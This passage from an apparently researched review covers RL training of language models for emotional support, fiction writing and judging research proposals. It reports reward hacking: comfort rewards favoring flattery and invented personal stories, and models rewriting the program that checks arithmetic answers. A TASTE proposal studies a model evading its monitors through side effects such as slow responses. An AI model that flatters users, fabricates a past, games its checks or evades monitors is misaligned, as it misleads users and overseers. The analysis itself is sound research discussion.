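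In everyday chat, the same simulator plays people who want to talk about their interests or who wait for the other side to keep the conversation going. The best trained model scored 62.1 on this test, well above its score before training but far below GPT-4o's 80.9. OpenAI's o3 scored 16 points lower than the trained model on emotional support (62.7) but 21 points higher on everyday chat (83.0). The small model seems to have caught up with much larger ones mainly in the kind of conversation it was trained on.

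### What thinking added

With PPO, thinking before each reply raised the emotional support score by 17.5 points. With GRPO, it added only 3.7. The share of conversations that ended at the highest mood rose from 24% to 42% with PPO and from 26% to 34% with GRPO. For two separate sets of 100 conversations, the standard error of such a difference is about 6.5 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58 + 0.24 \times 0.76}{100}} \approx 0.065$$

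The difference with PPO is therefore probably real, while the one with GRPO could easily be chance.

Thinking also changed what the models did. An AI judge rated the PPO model that thinks higher for empathy and insight into the user's situation, and the direct model higher for practical suggestions. In the conversation about the rejected idea, the direct model suggests writing the idea down so that they can go over it together that evening. A person might well find this more useful than praise, but it is further from what the simulated user secretly wants.

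In their work on general questions, Li and colleagues combined one model's thoughts with another's replies. Wang and colleagues didn't do this, so it is unclear whether RL improved the thinking itself or taught the model to write better replies after it. The private notes in the published conversation are short and mostly name the user's feelings and needs. Naming these may be enough to keep a model from starting on a list of advice.

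Emotional training had little effect on mathematics and programming. MATH500 scores fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points, or two to 13 problems out of 500, and scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose by 1.3 to 6.6 points. Yin and colleagues had found that training on chat requests improved a base model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. The model that Wang and colleagues used already followed instructions, so it had much less to gain from learning to give a clear answer. Their results suggest that a developer can add emotional training without much damage to checkable skills, and that learning to comfort people does little to improve a model's mathematics.

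### Whether the emotion score verifies anything

Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable because the score follows from set steps of reasoning about the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. They contrast this with reward models, which give scores without reasons. The written reasons help a developer see why a reply scored badly, but the developer may not be able to confirm that they are correct. DeepSeek-V3 produces both the reasons and the score, whereas the stored answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on the program that checks it.

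The score cannot be wrong about the simulated user, because the simulator's output defines what that invented person feels. When the aim is to comfort real people, the score is an estimate of how they would feel. DeepSeek-V3 learned how people react mostly from human writing, followed by further training, so its reward imitates human reactions even though nobody collected ratings for this project. In the terms used earlier, *RLVER* imitates judgements rather than outputs, and it is closer to reward models and AI judges than to checkers.

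The scores also depend a good deal on the simulated users' temperament. Wang and colleagues made a more demanding simulated user that reveals less about its feelings and accepts only replies that address its hidden intention. It reacted positively to 33% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the standard version. With the demanding version, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Real people presumably differ at least as much, and the method gives no way to tell which version is closer to them.

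Training with the demanding users gave worse results than training with the standard ones. On the standard test, the PPO model that thinks scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the direct model scored only 19.8. Both models also did worse when tested with the demanding users themselves, probably because almost every attempt fails during training, as with mathematics problems that are too hard for the model. A developer may have to choose between simulated users who are easy to learn from and ones who are harder to please with general encouragement.

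Wang and colleagues respond to the worry about realism by citing earlier work on the simulator. They report that, in that work, its scores correlated strongly with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in individual replies. Such a correlation would show that the simulator can rank ordinary conversations sensibly, but it could weaken once RL has searched for replies that score highly, as happened with other AI judges. The test would not reveal such a weakening, because DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing.

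Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which an early version of ChatGPT answered patients' questions from an online forum, and human raters found its answers more empathetic than those of physicians. This shows that a model can write text that people recognise as kind, but the raters were not the patients who needed the answers. In a firmer test of *RLVER*, people who were upset would talk to the versions of the model from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and report how they felt at the end and again a week later.

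### When comfort becomes flattery

The second question matters because people can feel better after a conversation that does them no good. The reward in *RLVER* depends only on the user's mood at the end, so a reply that pleases the user but misleads them can score as high as one that also helps. In the conversation about the rejected idea, for example, the boss may have been right that the idea lacked depth, but the model speaks of solid expertise and praises the user's professional judgement without asking what the idea was.

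Some training scenarios reward this almost by design. In 66 of the 500, the user believes that they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. In another 57, the user wants sincere praise for what they did. Together these make up about a quarter of the scenarios. The simulator is instructed to judge whether a reply suits the user's hidden intention, not whether the user deserves the agreement or praise.

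The other scenarios are a partial defence. In 132 of them, the user wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong, so plain flattery should score badly. In another 118, the user wants advice or an explanation of other people's behaviour. Wang and colleagues hope this variety will keep the model from exploiting any single preference.

Wang and colleagues' record of what the models did during training suggests that the variety was not enough. They had DeepSeek-V3 classify the replies by strategy. Praise became much more frequent, and what they call deep empathy rose about eightfold in the PPO model that thinks. Advice and analysis of the problem remained rare, although half of the simulated users wanted something like that. DeepSeek-V3 may have classified some analysis as deep empathy, which includes working out a user's hidden intention. But they point out that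 the standard simulator can also react well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal. A model that encourages everyone would then do well with most users, including many who came for criticism.

Wang and colleagues see the same record as a success. They describe praise and empathy as the authentic skill, and advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward prevents. This is often right for a grieving friend, since offering a list of suggestions can be a way of not listening. But when someone was mostly to blame for a quarrel with a colleague, agreeing with them takes less effort than giving an honest answer they can accept.

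A related problem is that the category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user by describing what one would have done oneself, and telling a story from one's own life. The guide for classifying replies gives the example of a supporter who cried under the quilt in the last year of high school. A language model has no such past, so any story like this would be false. The training prompt encourages this pretence by telling the model that it is chatting with a friend. In the conversation about the rejected idea, the direct model offers to go out for a bite to eat. If the simulated user treats the offer as real, its mood can improve as much as if a real friend had made it.

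Wang and colleagues checked for one common form of reward hacking, in which a model writes longer replies to get higher scores. Length alone did not explain the higher scores, because the thinking model trained with GRPO wrote less than the direct one for most of the training. Flattery is harder to measure than length, because one would need to know whether the praise was deserved.

In a simulation, a developer can know this, because the background to each scenario already describes the course of the conflict and its causes, and could also state what the user did wrong. A separate judge could then deduct points from a reply that denies it, while the simulated user continued to score how the reply felt. If the friend had ignored her dog's symptoms for a month and asked whether it was her fault, the model would have to find a reply that is both kind and true. The reply's truthfulness would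 be easier to verify because the facts are fixed in advance, but the score for kindness would still depend on DeepSeek-V3's simulation of her reaction.

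## Writing stories

Researchers who train models to write fiction depend on comparisons, either between two of the model's stories or between a model's story and a person's, because a short story contains hardly anything that a judge could check against a known fact. By contrast, a developer who invents a quarrel can decide in advance who was at fault and have a judge check the model's replies against that.

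The result of comparing stories depends on who compares them and how much they see. An AI judge may prefer stories that people would find tiresome, because AI judges tend to share tastes. Readers may enjoy a story without knowing that the model has written many similar ones. They may also enjoy a skilful imitation that contains nothing new. Most experiments on fiction use AI judges, a few use human readers, and hardly any test for originality.

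### Training against a judge that compares

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) used RL alone to train the base model Qwen3-32B-Base to write, without first showing it example answers. They used mostly Chinese text.

Jia and colleagues built the judge from the same base model. Given a request and two responses, it writes principles that suit the request, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. They first trained it to imitate about 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only critiques that agreed with the recorded preference whichever response came first. They then used RL on about 10,000 pairs of responses from the company's own collection. The judge earned a positive reward for giving the preferred response the higher score and a negative one for giving it the lower score. This is RLVR with a recorded preference as the stored answer. A program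 can check exactly whether the judge's verdict matches that preference, but the preference only records someone's taste.

To train the writer, the method takes a group of 16 responses to the same request and picks one at random as a temporary reference. If $S_i$ is the judge's score for response $i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ its score for the reference, the advantage is

$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

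If nine responses beat the reference, training makes those nine more likely and the others less likely. If 13 beat it, the method discards the request, because a comparison that almost every response wins does little to separate good responses from bad ones. The reference always comes from the model's latest attempts, so the standard rises as the model improves.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues also trained models with an ordinary reward model, which scores one response at a time. They repeated both kinds of training from a model that had already been through SFT:

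| Training | WritingBench | Company's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| RL, ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| RL, comparing judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| SFT | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| SFT, then RL with ordinary reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| SFT, then RL with comparing judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The model with the highest score on WritingBench, a public test of writing, had at times produced gibberish during training. It also tended to explain how well it had met the request, and these explanations were about seven times as long as Writing-Zero's.

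On pairs of normal creative texts, the ordinary reward model nevertheless agreed with the recorded preference more often than the comparing judge did (64.7% against 57.5%). A judge's accuracy on normal pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well it judges the strange responses that RL finds. However, Jia and colleagues changed the RL algorithm along with the judge, so the comparison doesn't show that judging in pairs caused the difference in results. The ordinary reward model also did far less harm when training started from the SFT model, perhaps because that model was less likely to produce gibberish.

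The company's own test is not neutral either, because its scores come from another reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on preferences about responses to the same 211 requests. They say this model agrees closely with human judgement. They also had people compare responses to 166 requests. People rated Writing-R1 better than the SFT model 47 times, worse 13 times and equal 106 times, so they noticed the benefit of RL. They rated it better than the model trained by SFT and the ordinary reward model 28 times, worse 18 times and equal 120 times. If those two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The advantage of the comparing judge is therefore much clearer in the automatic scores than in people's ratings.

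### How RL narrows a model's stories

A model can improve on every such measure while its stories become more alike. The RL objective given earlier, an expected reward minus a penalty for drift, explains why. The distribution of replies that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model starts out writing about lighthouses and bus strikes equally often, and a judge prefers its lighthouse stories to a rival's 25% of the time and its bus strike stories 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, the model that best meets this objective writes $e^{0.05/0.01} = e^5$, or about 148, times as many lighthouse stories as bus strike stories. Without the penalty, it never writes about bus strikes. Real training moves the model in this direction but stops long before it gets that far. A model that imitated its examples perfectly would instead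 write each kind of story as often as it appears in them.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. About half the stories had a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

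Copying what is common in the training text can't fully explain how the models picked up this habit. Hamilton and Mimno searched for the eleven words in the training data of OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute publishes. The words were rare in the web text used for prediction. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later training data contained any of them. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the data for a stage that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 10.9% in the RL data. Small collections used with methods that favour some answers over others seem to have had an outsized influence.

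Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, both common in the other stories, and that stories about a kindly lighthouse keeper are left. They leave this question for later work. They measured the data for each training stage but not the stories OLMo 3 wrote before and after it, so they can't say which stage caused the narrowing. A request that names no subject brings out a model's defaults more than most real requests do, although they report similar behaviour with more complex requests.

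A reward that scores each story separately has trouble preventing a model from writing similar stories, since nothing is wrong with a single story about a lighthouse. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore describes rewards that increase when the stories in a group differ in genre, style, tone and names. Its method first trains the model further on predicting creative writing, then applies these rewards together with a check on basic quality.

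### Rewarding stories that could pass as human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human writing to keep RL from narrowing a model. Their method, developed at MIT, is called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). It trains two networks side by side. One writes, and the other, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a person wrote a given text. The reward for text $y$ is

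$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,y \text{ passes the check}\,\big] \times D\big(\phi(y), x\big)$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is whatever the discriminator sees of the text, which may be an extract or a summary. The discriminator keeps learning throughout training, from human texts and from the writer's passing attempts. If $h(z)$ is how often people answer a given prompt with a text that has features $z$, and $m(z)$ is how often the model does, a perfect discriminator would estimate

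$$D = \frac{h(z)}{h(z) + m(z)}$$

This reward discourages any feature that the model overuses, even if nobody has noticed the problem or written a rule about it. When Damani and colleagues used RL without the discriminator to train a model to write stories, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. Suppose the discriminator's only input was whether a story was ominous, and the model wrote ominous stories exactly half the time. A passing story would earn $0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$ if it was ominous and $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$ if it was not. The model would earn more by using other tones until only 10% of its stories were ominous, at which point both kinds would earn 0.5.

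Multiplying the two parts instead of adding them makes the check come first. In one experiment, models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by rewriting the program that tested their answer. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.02 to an obvious cheat and 0.5 to an honest attempt:

| Attempt | Passes the check | $D$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
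| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cheat | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

A model that can't yet solve the puzzles doubles its reward by cheating if the two parts of the reward are added, but gains almost nothing if they are multiplied. With the product, solving a puzzle honestly earns 25 times as much reward as cheating. The product also gives no reward for text that looks human but fails, and the developer doesn't have to choose a weight to balance the two parts. In the experiment, VARL cheated on about 1% of puzzles, while models trained by SFT and then ordinary RL cheated on more than 96%. The choice between sum and product mattered much less when models learned to repair faulty computer programs, because making repairs small and human-looking didn't conflict with making them correct.

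The repair experiment also shows that a model learns to make small changes like people's more easily than it learns to fix the program. Damani and colleagues used 22,000 repairs made by people, who usually change only a few symbols. A model trained by SFT on these repairs made similarly small changes but often left the program broken. A model rewarded only for fooling the discriminator did much the same. RL with the check alone produced more working programs, mostly by rewriting them from scratch. VARL raised the success rate from 50% to 65% and kept its changes about as small as people's.

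Damani and colleagues explain that the small size of the change is easy to see in an example, but the reason it works is only implicit. The SFT model was also at a disadvantage because the human examples contained no reasoning for it to learn from. But the model trained on the discriminator alone did reason before answering, and it didn't become more accurate either. A model that imitates stories might likewise pick up their length, genre and tone long before it learns what makes a story worth reading.

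### What the discriminator did for stories

Damani and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 highly rated stories from a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts. The resulting model was the starting point for the other methods. The "verifiable" part of the reward was an AI judge's opinion, since a model's story passed the check if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred it to the human story for the same prompt.

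A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, compared the stories in the final test, which used 200 prompts and different instructions. It also sorted every story by 15 features, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. Two figures summarise these labels. If a share $p_k$ of the model's stories and a share $q_k$ of the human stories have label $k$, then for each feature

$$\text{variety} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad \text{distance from people} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

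A model that gave every story the same ending would have zero variety on that feature. If 50% of the model's stories and 10% of people's stories were ominous, and all other tones counted as one label, the distance would be 0.4.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RL with the judge alone did slightly better, but its stories were the least varied of all the methods and the furthest from human writing. About 30% of them were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to human ones but hardly raised the win rate. SFT lowered the win rate and, more surprisingly, moved the stories further from human ones, because they became incoherent and repetitive. SFT trains a model to continue text that people wrote, so the model never learns to recover from its own small mistakes, which build up over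 a long story.

An increase from 2% to 22% is large, but the model still lost nearly four comparisons in five. With 200 prompts, the standard error on a win rate of 22% is about three points, so the small lead of RL with the judge alone could be chance. VARL reached a similar win rate without the loss of variety. Using a stronger drift penalty instead kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones, though never as close as VARL did, and limited the gain in win rate.

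One prompt said that elves and dwarves had received portals to this world, while humans had made their own. The story from the model trained by RL alone describes a flood of people with glowing eyes and ends with a series of one-line pronouncements about darkness and light. VARL's story has a farmer, a missing brother and a happy ending, and sounds more like something a forum user would write, but its plot makes little sense. The farmer wonders where his brother's belongings are, and a few lines later he is repairing them. The SFT story features a villager named Elara, one of the words that Hamilton and Mimno found everywhere, so copying Reddit's writers may not have removed Llama's habit of using it.

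The oddities of the farmer's story are easier to understand given that the discriminator judged only summaries of the stories. Gemini summarised each story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style and originality), in at most three sentences each. VARL therefore taught the model to write stories whose summaries resemble summaries of human stories. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories instead, it relied mainly on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. No person rated any of the stories, so the experiment shows that the method can score well with an AI judge without making stories all alike, but not that readers would like them.

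### Fine-tuning on one author's books

SFT did worst in that experiment, but it did very well in the most careful test with human readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. These programmes award a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), a common qualification among literary novelists.

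The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. Writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

The models wrote under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and excerpts as the writers. In the second, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. Each copy learned to produce the author's words from the description. This stage was plain SFT, with no reward, judge or rating. The researchers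 left the passages used for the writing tasks out of the training data.

Readers compared a human passage with a model's passage without knowing which was which. In some comparisons, they chose the better written passage. In others, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees. Together they made 10,920 choices.

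Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which need some care. If readers choose the model's passage with probability $p$, the odds of choosing it are $p/(1-p)$ and the odds of choosing the human passage are $(1-p)/p$. The ratio between them is

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The square makes preferences look stronger than they are. For example, expert readers' ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted text sounds like an eightfold preference for the human passages, but it means that they chose them about 2.8 times as often. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the model, with the figures for prompting converted by this formula:

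| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
| Experts, quality of writing | 27 | 58 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57 | 70 |

Experts rejected the prompted models' prose by almost three to one, although general readers liked it. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the models' prose. The change was largest for style, which the training copied, but the experts also came to prefer the models' prose for quality. That preference was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%.

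General readers also disagreed a great deal with one another. Their agreement on quality was about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, while the experts' agreement was 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text. A group can have a reliable average preference even when its members differ this much, but the average then does little to predict what any one reader will enjoy. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an online quiz by *The New York Times* that found a smaller preference, with 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferring the AI text.

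Fine-tuning likely caused the reversal by removing habits that mark text as machine-written. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the less likely experts were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a measurable effect of this kind. Fine-tuning worked about as well for authors with a few books as for authors with many. These results suggest that GPT-4o could already write well but that its usual style kept it from doing so. That style probably came in part from training on ratings, though the experiment didn't test this.

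The fine-tuned and prompted results are not perfectly comparable, because the fine-tuned results come from one model and 30 living authors, while the prompted results come from three models and 50 authors, some of them dead. Each fine-tuned copy wrote only one passage, so the fine-tuning result rests on 30 passages. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues combined both groups of readers, the fine-tuned model won on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky passages are unlikely to explain the result.

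Several differences may explain why SFT failed for Damani and colleagues but succeeded here. GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, and prize-winning novels are better examples than popular Reddit posts. A model is also unlikely to become incoherent in a 450-word passage whose content is laid out in advance. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that models of the time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent by themselves.

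The study is evidence against Karpathy's description of imitation as the weaker method. For this task, copying good examples took a model from clearly below trained writers to slightly above them, in those writers' opinion. This doesn't contradict the argument that a perfect imitator can't outdo its sources, because the model learned from Han Kang's books and nobody asked readers whether it wrote better than she does. Its competitors were early-career writers who tried to sound like her after reading 20 excerpts.

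### Whether good writing can be trained

In *Infinite midwit* (2026), an essay in Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni is much more pessimistic about what training can do. He distinguishes objective intelligence, which solves problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, from subjective intelligence, which deals with vague questions such as how to live a good life. Writing needs both, but he says developers can train only the first kind. In his view, models have mastered grammar and syntax, but their prose has always been lifeless.

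He gives two reasons. First, people can't say exactly what is wrong with a model's prose, so they can't measure it, and training can only reduce what someone can measure. Second, a writer's words are like a recipe that readers use to recreate a feeling from their own memories, and a model has read the recipes but never tasted the food. His evidence is his own boredom, similar complaints that three other writers had recently published, and his occasional attempts to get leading models to write his posts.

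The expert readers' choices support Mastroianni's observation. They rejected prompted text nearly three times out of four, and he presumably tested the models by prompting too. But the fine-tuning results weaken his argument about measurement. Nobody had to define what was wrong with GPT-4o's prose or score it. The training made an author's actual words more likely, and many of the faults disappeared. Imitating good examples avoids the measurement problem, but Mastroianni doesn't discuss imitation when he explains why the wall exists.

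His appeal to other writers also weakens his argument. If people who care about words agree about which prose is dead, a developer can collect their judgements and train on them. The experts' choices were far from random, and Jia and colleagues trained their judge on preferences of this sort. Their human comparisons are weak evidence that such training improves writing, since people saw no difference in most cases and the requests included everyday tasks as well as literature. VARL has even less bearing on his claim. Its discriminator does learn a difference that nobody has described, but it learned from summaries, which are unlikely to preserve whatever makes a sentence come alive.

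The argument from experience is harder to test. A fine-tuned model can evidently affect readers without having lived through anything, at least for a page or so. Mastroianni could reply that the feeling came from the authors, whose books supplied the style and whose original passages supplied the events. None of these experiments rules that out. The model's wording overlapped little with the originals, but someone else had already decided what was worth writing about. Mastroianni believes his job is safe because no data center contains his particular thoughts, and a test that gives the model an outline can't show whether he is right.

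A test of new ideas would have to let the model choose its subjects and collect many pieces from it, since a single passage can't show whether the model repeats its ideas. The measures of variety come closer to such a test, but a model with a human-like mixture of genres and endings can still write a conventional story every time. VARL's reward discourages some kinds of originality. If people never write stories with features $z$, then $h(z) = 0$, and a perfect discriminator gives such a story no reward however good it is. The summaries include a comment on originality, so VARL can train a model to seem about as original as the forum's popular writers, but it doesn't reward any originality beyond that.

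## Judging research proposals

A research proposal, unlike a story, can be tested by carrying it out. But a project takes months, its value may not be clear for years, and rejected proposals are usually never carried out. So researchers have instead tested models against experts' opinions, citation counts and reviews of finished papers.

### How TASTE chose its pairs

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer. All the proposals were for research in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which developed nine of the 19 models tested.

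Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues collected 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched to the programme and had the model infer questions that could have prompted them. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, which favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, left three for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all. One was to study whether a model trying to evade its monitors could learn anything useful from side effects such as slow responses.

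Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four people scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each person's preferences against the scores of the other pair, who had not heard that person's discussion.

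Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 68% of comparisons where the person giving the preference felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues attribute the increase to the discussion and the confidence filter together. The evidence that discussion alone helped is weaker. Agreement on strongly confident preferences was already 59% before the discussions, and with about 60 or 70 comparisons, the rise to 68% is only about one standard error. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49%.

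The final test uses only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and it limits each proposal to ten appearances. These rules left 92 pairs out of about 14,000 possible comparisons, assuming the ten researchers shared the work evenly. The other researchers' scores agreed with the recorded preference on 77% of the 92 pairs. A stricter check, using only people who had scored both proposals, found 83% agreement but covered 50 pairs.

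### Agreement in place of truth

Nobody knows which proposal in any of the 92 pairs would have led to better research. Baig and colleagues rely on agreement because experts who separately reach the same verdict are probably responding to real differences between the proposals. Like a majority vote, agreement doesn't remove errors that the judges share. The ten researchers came from one training programme and one research centre, so they may well share assumptions about which techniques are promising. Two of them supplied 65 of the 92 preferences.

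The researchers' recorded discussions show what a filter for agreement removes. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by cause. About 37% came from misreadings, confusing or ambiguous text, or not knowing earlier work, and a test loses nothing by leaving these out. But another 44% came from differing expectations about what would work or differing views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. Research managers need the most help with this second kind. People probably also feel most confident judging familiar ideas, in which case the filter removes unusual proposals more often than conventional ones.

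The filter is also imperfect in the other direction, because on 16 of the 92 pairs most of the other researchers' scores contradicted the recorded preference. A model could lose marks on those pairs for agreeing with the majority.

The researchers also worked quickly. They had 90 minutes alone with each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, and four more minutes to discuss each one. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the online forum LessWrong doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

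### What a score of 60% means

Fable 5 had the highest score, 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest, 41%. On 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 right answers, and the 95% interval is

$$\frac{55}{92} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.598 \times 0.402}{92}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.10$$

or roughly 50% to 70%. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would get 46 right on average, and would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time. But Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had tossed coins, the chance that at least one of them got 55 or more would be $1 - 0.96^{19}$, or about one half. Real models make similar choices, which lowers that chance somewhat. On the other hand, many pairs share a proposal, so the 92 pairs contain less information than 92 unrelated ones would.

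There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. Its results also varied a great deal between kinds of pair:

| Pairs | Number | Researchers (%) | Fable 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 77 | 60 |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | 70 | 62 |
| From different questions, questions shown | 74 | 76 | 69 |
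| From different questions, questions hidden | 74 | 76 | 61 |
| From the same question, question shown | 18 | 82 | 31 |
| From the same question, question hidden | 18 | 82 | 47 |

Researchers and models had the same instruction to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. Models often failed to ignore this when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, although on 18 pairs that is only about three more right answers per model. The models' habit of following the user's request closely, which is useful in an assistant, seems to have made their judgments less accurate here.

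The second row weakens the conclusion that models judge proposals worse than researchers do. Without the four proposals that appear in ten pairs each, the gap shrinks from 17 points to about eight, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

The ranking of the models isn't stable either. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting a particular researcher's choice, but 62% when Baig and colleagues asked for its own opinion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% after seeing examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41% with the same examples. Models that saw examples often picked up crude patterns, such as which techniques a certain researcher liked. Training on many more examples might teach models to imitate judgements less superficially.

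Baig and colleagues also had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated strongly with their own choices of proposal (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgements of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own. The models can apparently identify a quality that researchers value but give it too little weight when choosing, and training on human preferences could plausibly correct that.

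### Rating arguments instead of proposals

Models have improved more clearly at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. Most of the researchers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they built the index with Anthropic.

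The largest part, LMCA, contains 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts can often agree that an objection to a position is bad, even if they may never agree on whether the position is right. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. The second part, ACCoRD, tests only whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, so a model with unreasonable but consistent beliefs would pass. For example, the probability it gives to $A$ must be at least as high as the one it gives to $A$ and $B$ together. The third, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in unusual situations, such as dealing with a near copy of oneself. Random guessing scores 40%.

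The index rescales each part so that guessing earns 0, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\text{CRI} = 0.6 \times \text{LMCA} + 0.2 \times \text{ACCoRD} + 0.2 \times \text{DTBench}$$

Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because experts' ratings are noisy. The highest achievable score on the index is therefore about $0.6 \times 85 + 20 + 20 = 91$. Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6. The leading companies' scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

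Two fifths of the index comes from tests that a program can mark. Models have little room left to improve on one of them, DTBench, where Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. But LMCA scores have been rising too, which is evidence of progress on a task where human ratings are the only standard. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that these scores will start to approach their ceiling in about a year.

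Opus 5 can therefore lead this index and still do little better than chance in the main TASTE comparison. The small size of TASTE may explain part of the difference. The two also test different skills. A careful reader can often find the flaw in an argument just by reading it, whereas the value of a proposal depends on how an experiment turns out. Practice in mathematics seems more likely to help with finding flaws in arguments than with judging proposals.

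### Citations and acceptance as targets

Expert panels are expensive, but citation counts and conference decisions already exist for many papers. A developer could use RLVR to train a model to predict which of two papers attracted more citations, because those predictions can be verified even if taste in research can't. Jia and colleagues trained a judge of writing in a similar way, using recorded preferences.

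*TastyBench* (Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, 2025) tested models on a version of this task, defining taste as the ability to predict how quickly a paper would collect citations. Models close to the best of the time were quite bad at this when given only summaries, and the researchers came to suspect that citations were a flawed measure. Baig and colleagues note that *AI can learn scientific taste* (Jingqi Tong and colleagues, 2026) also uses citations as its measure.

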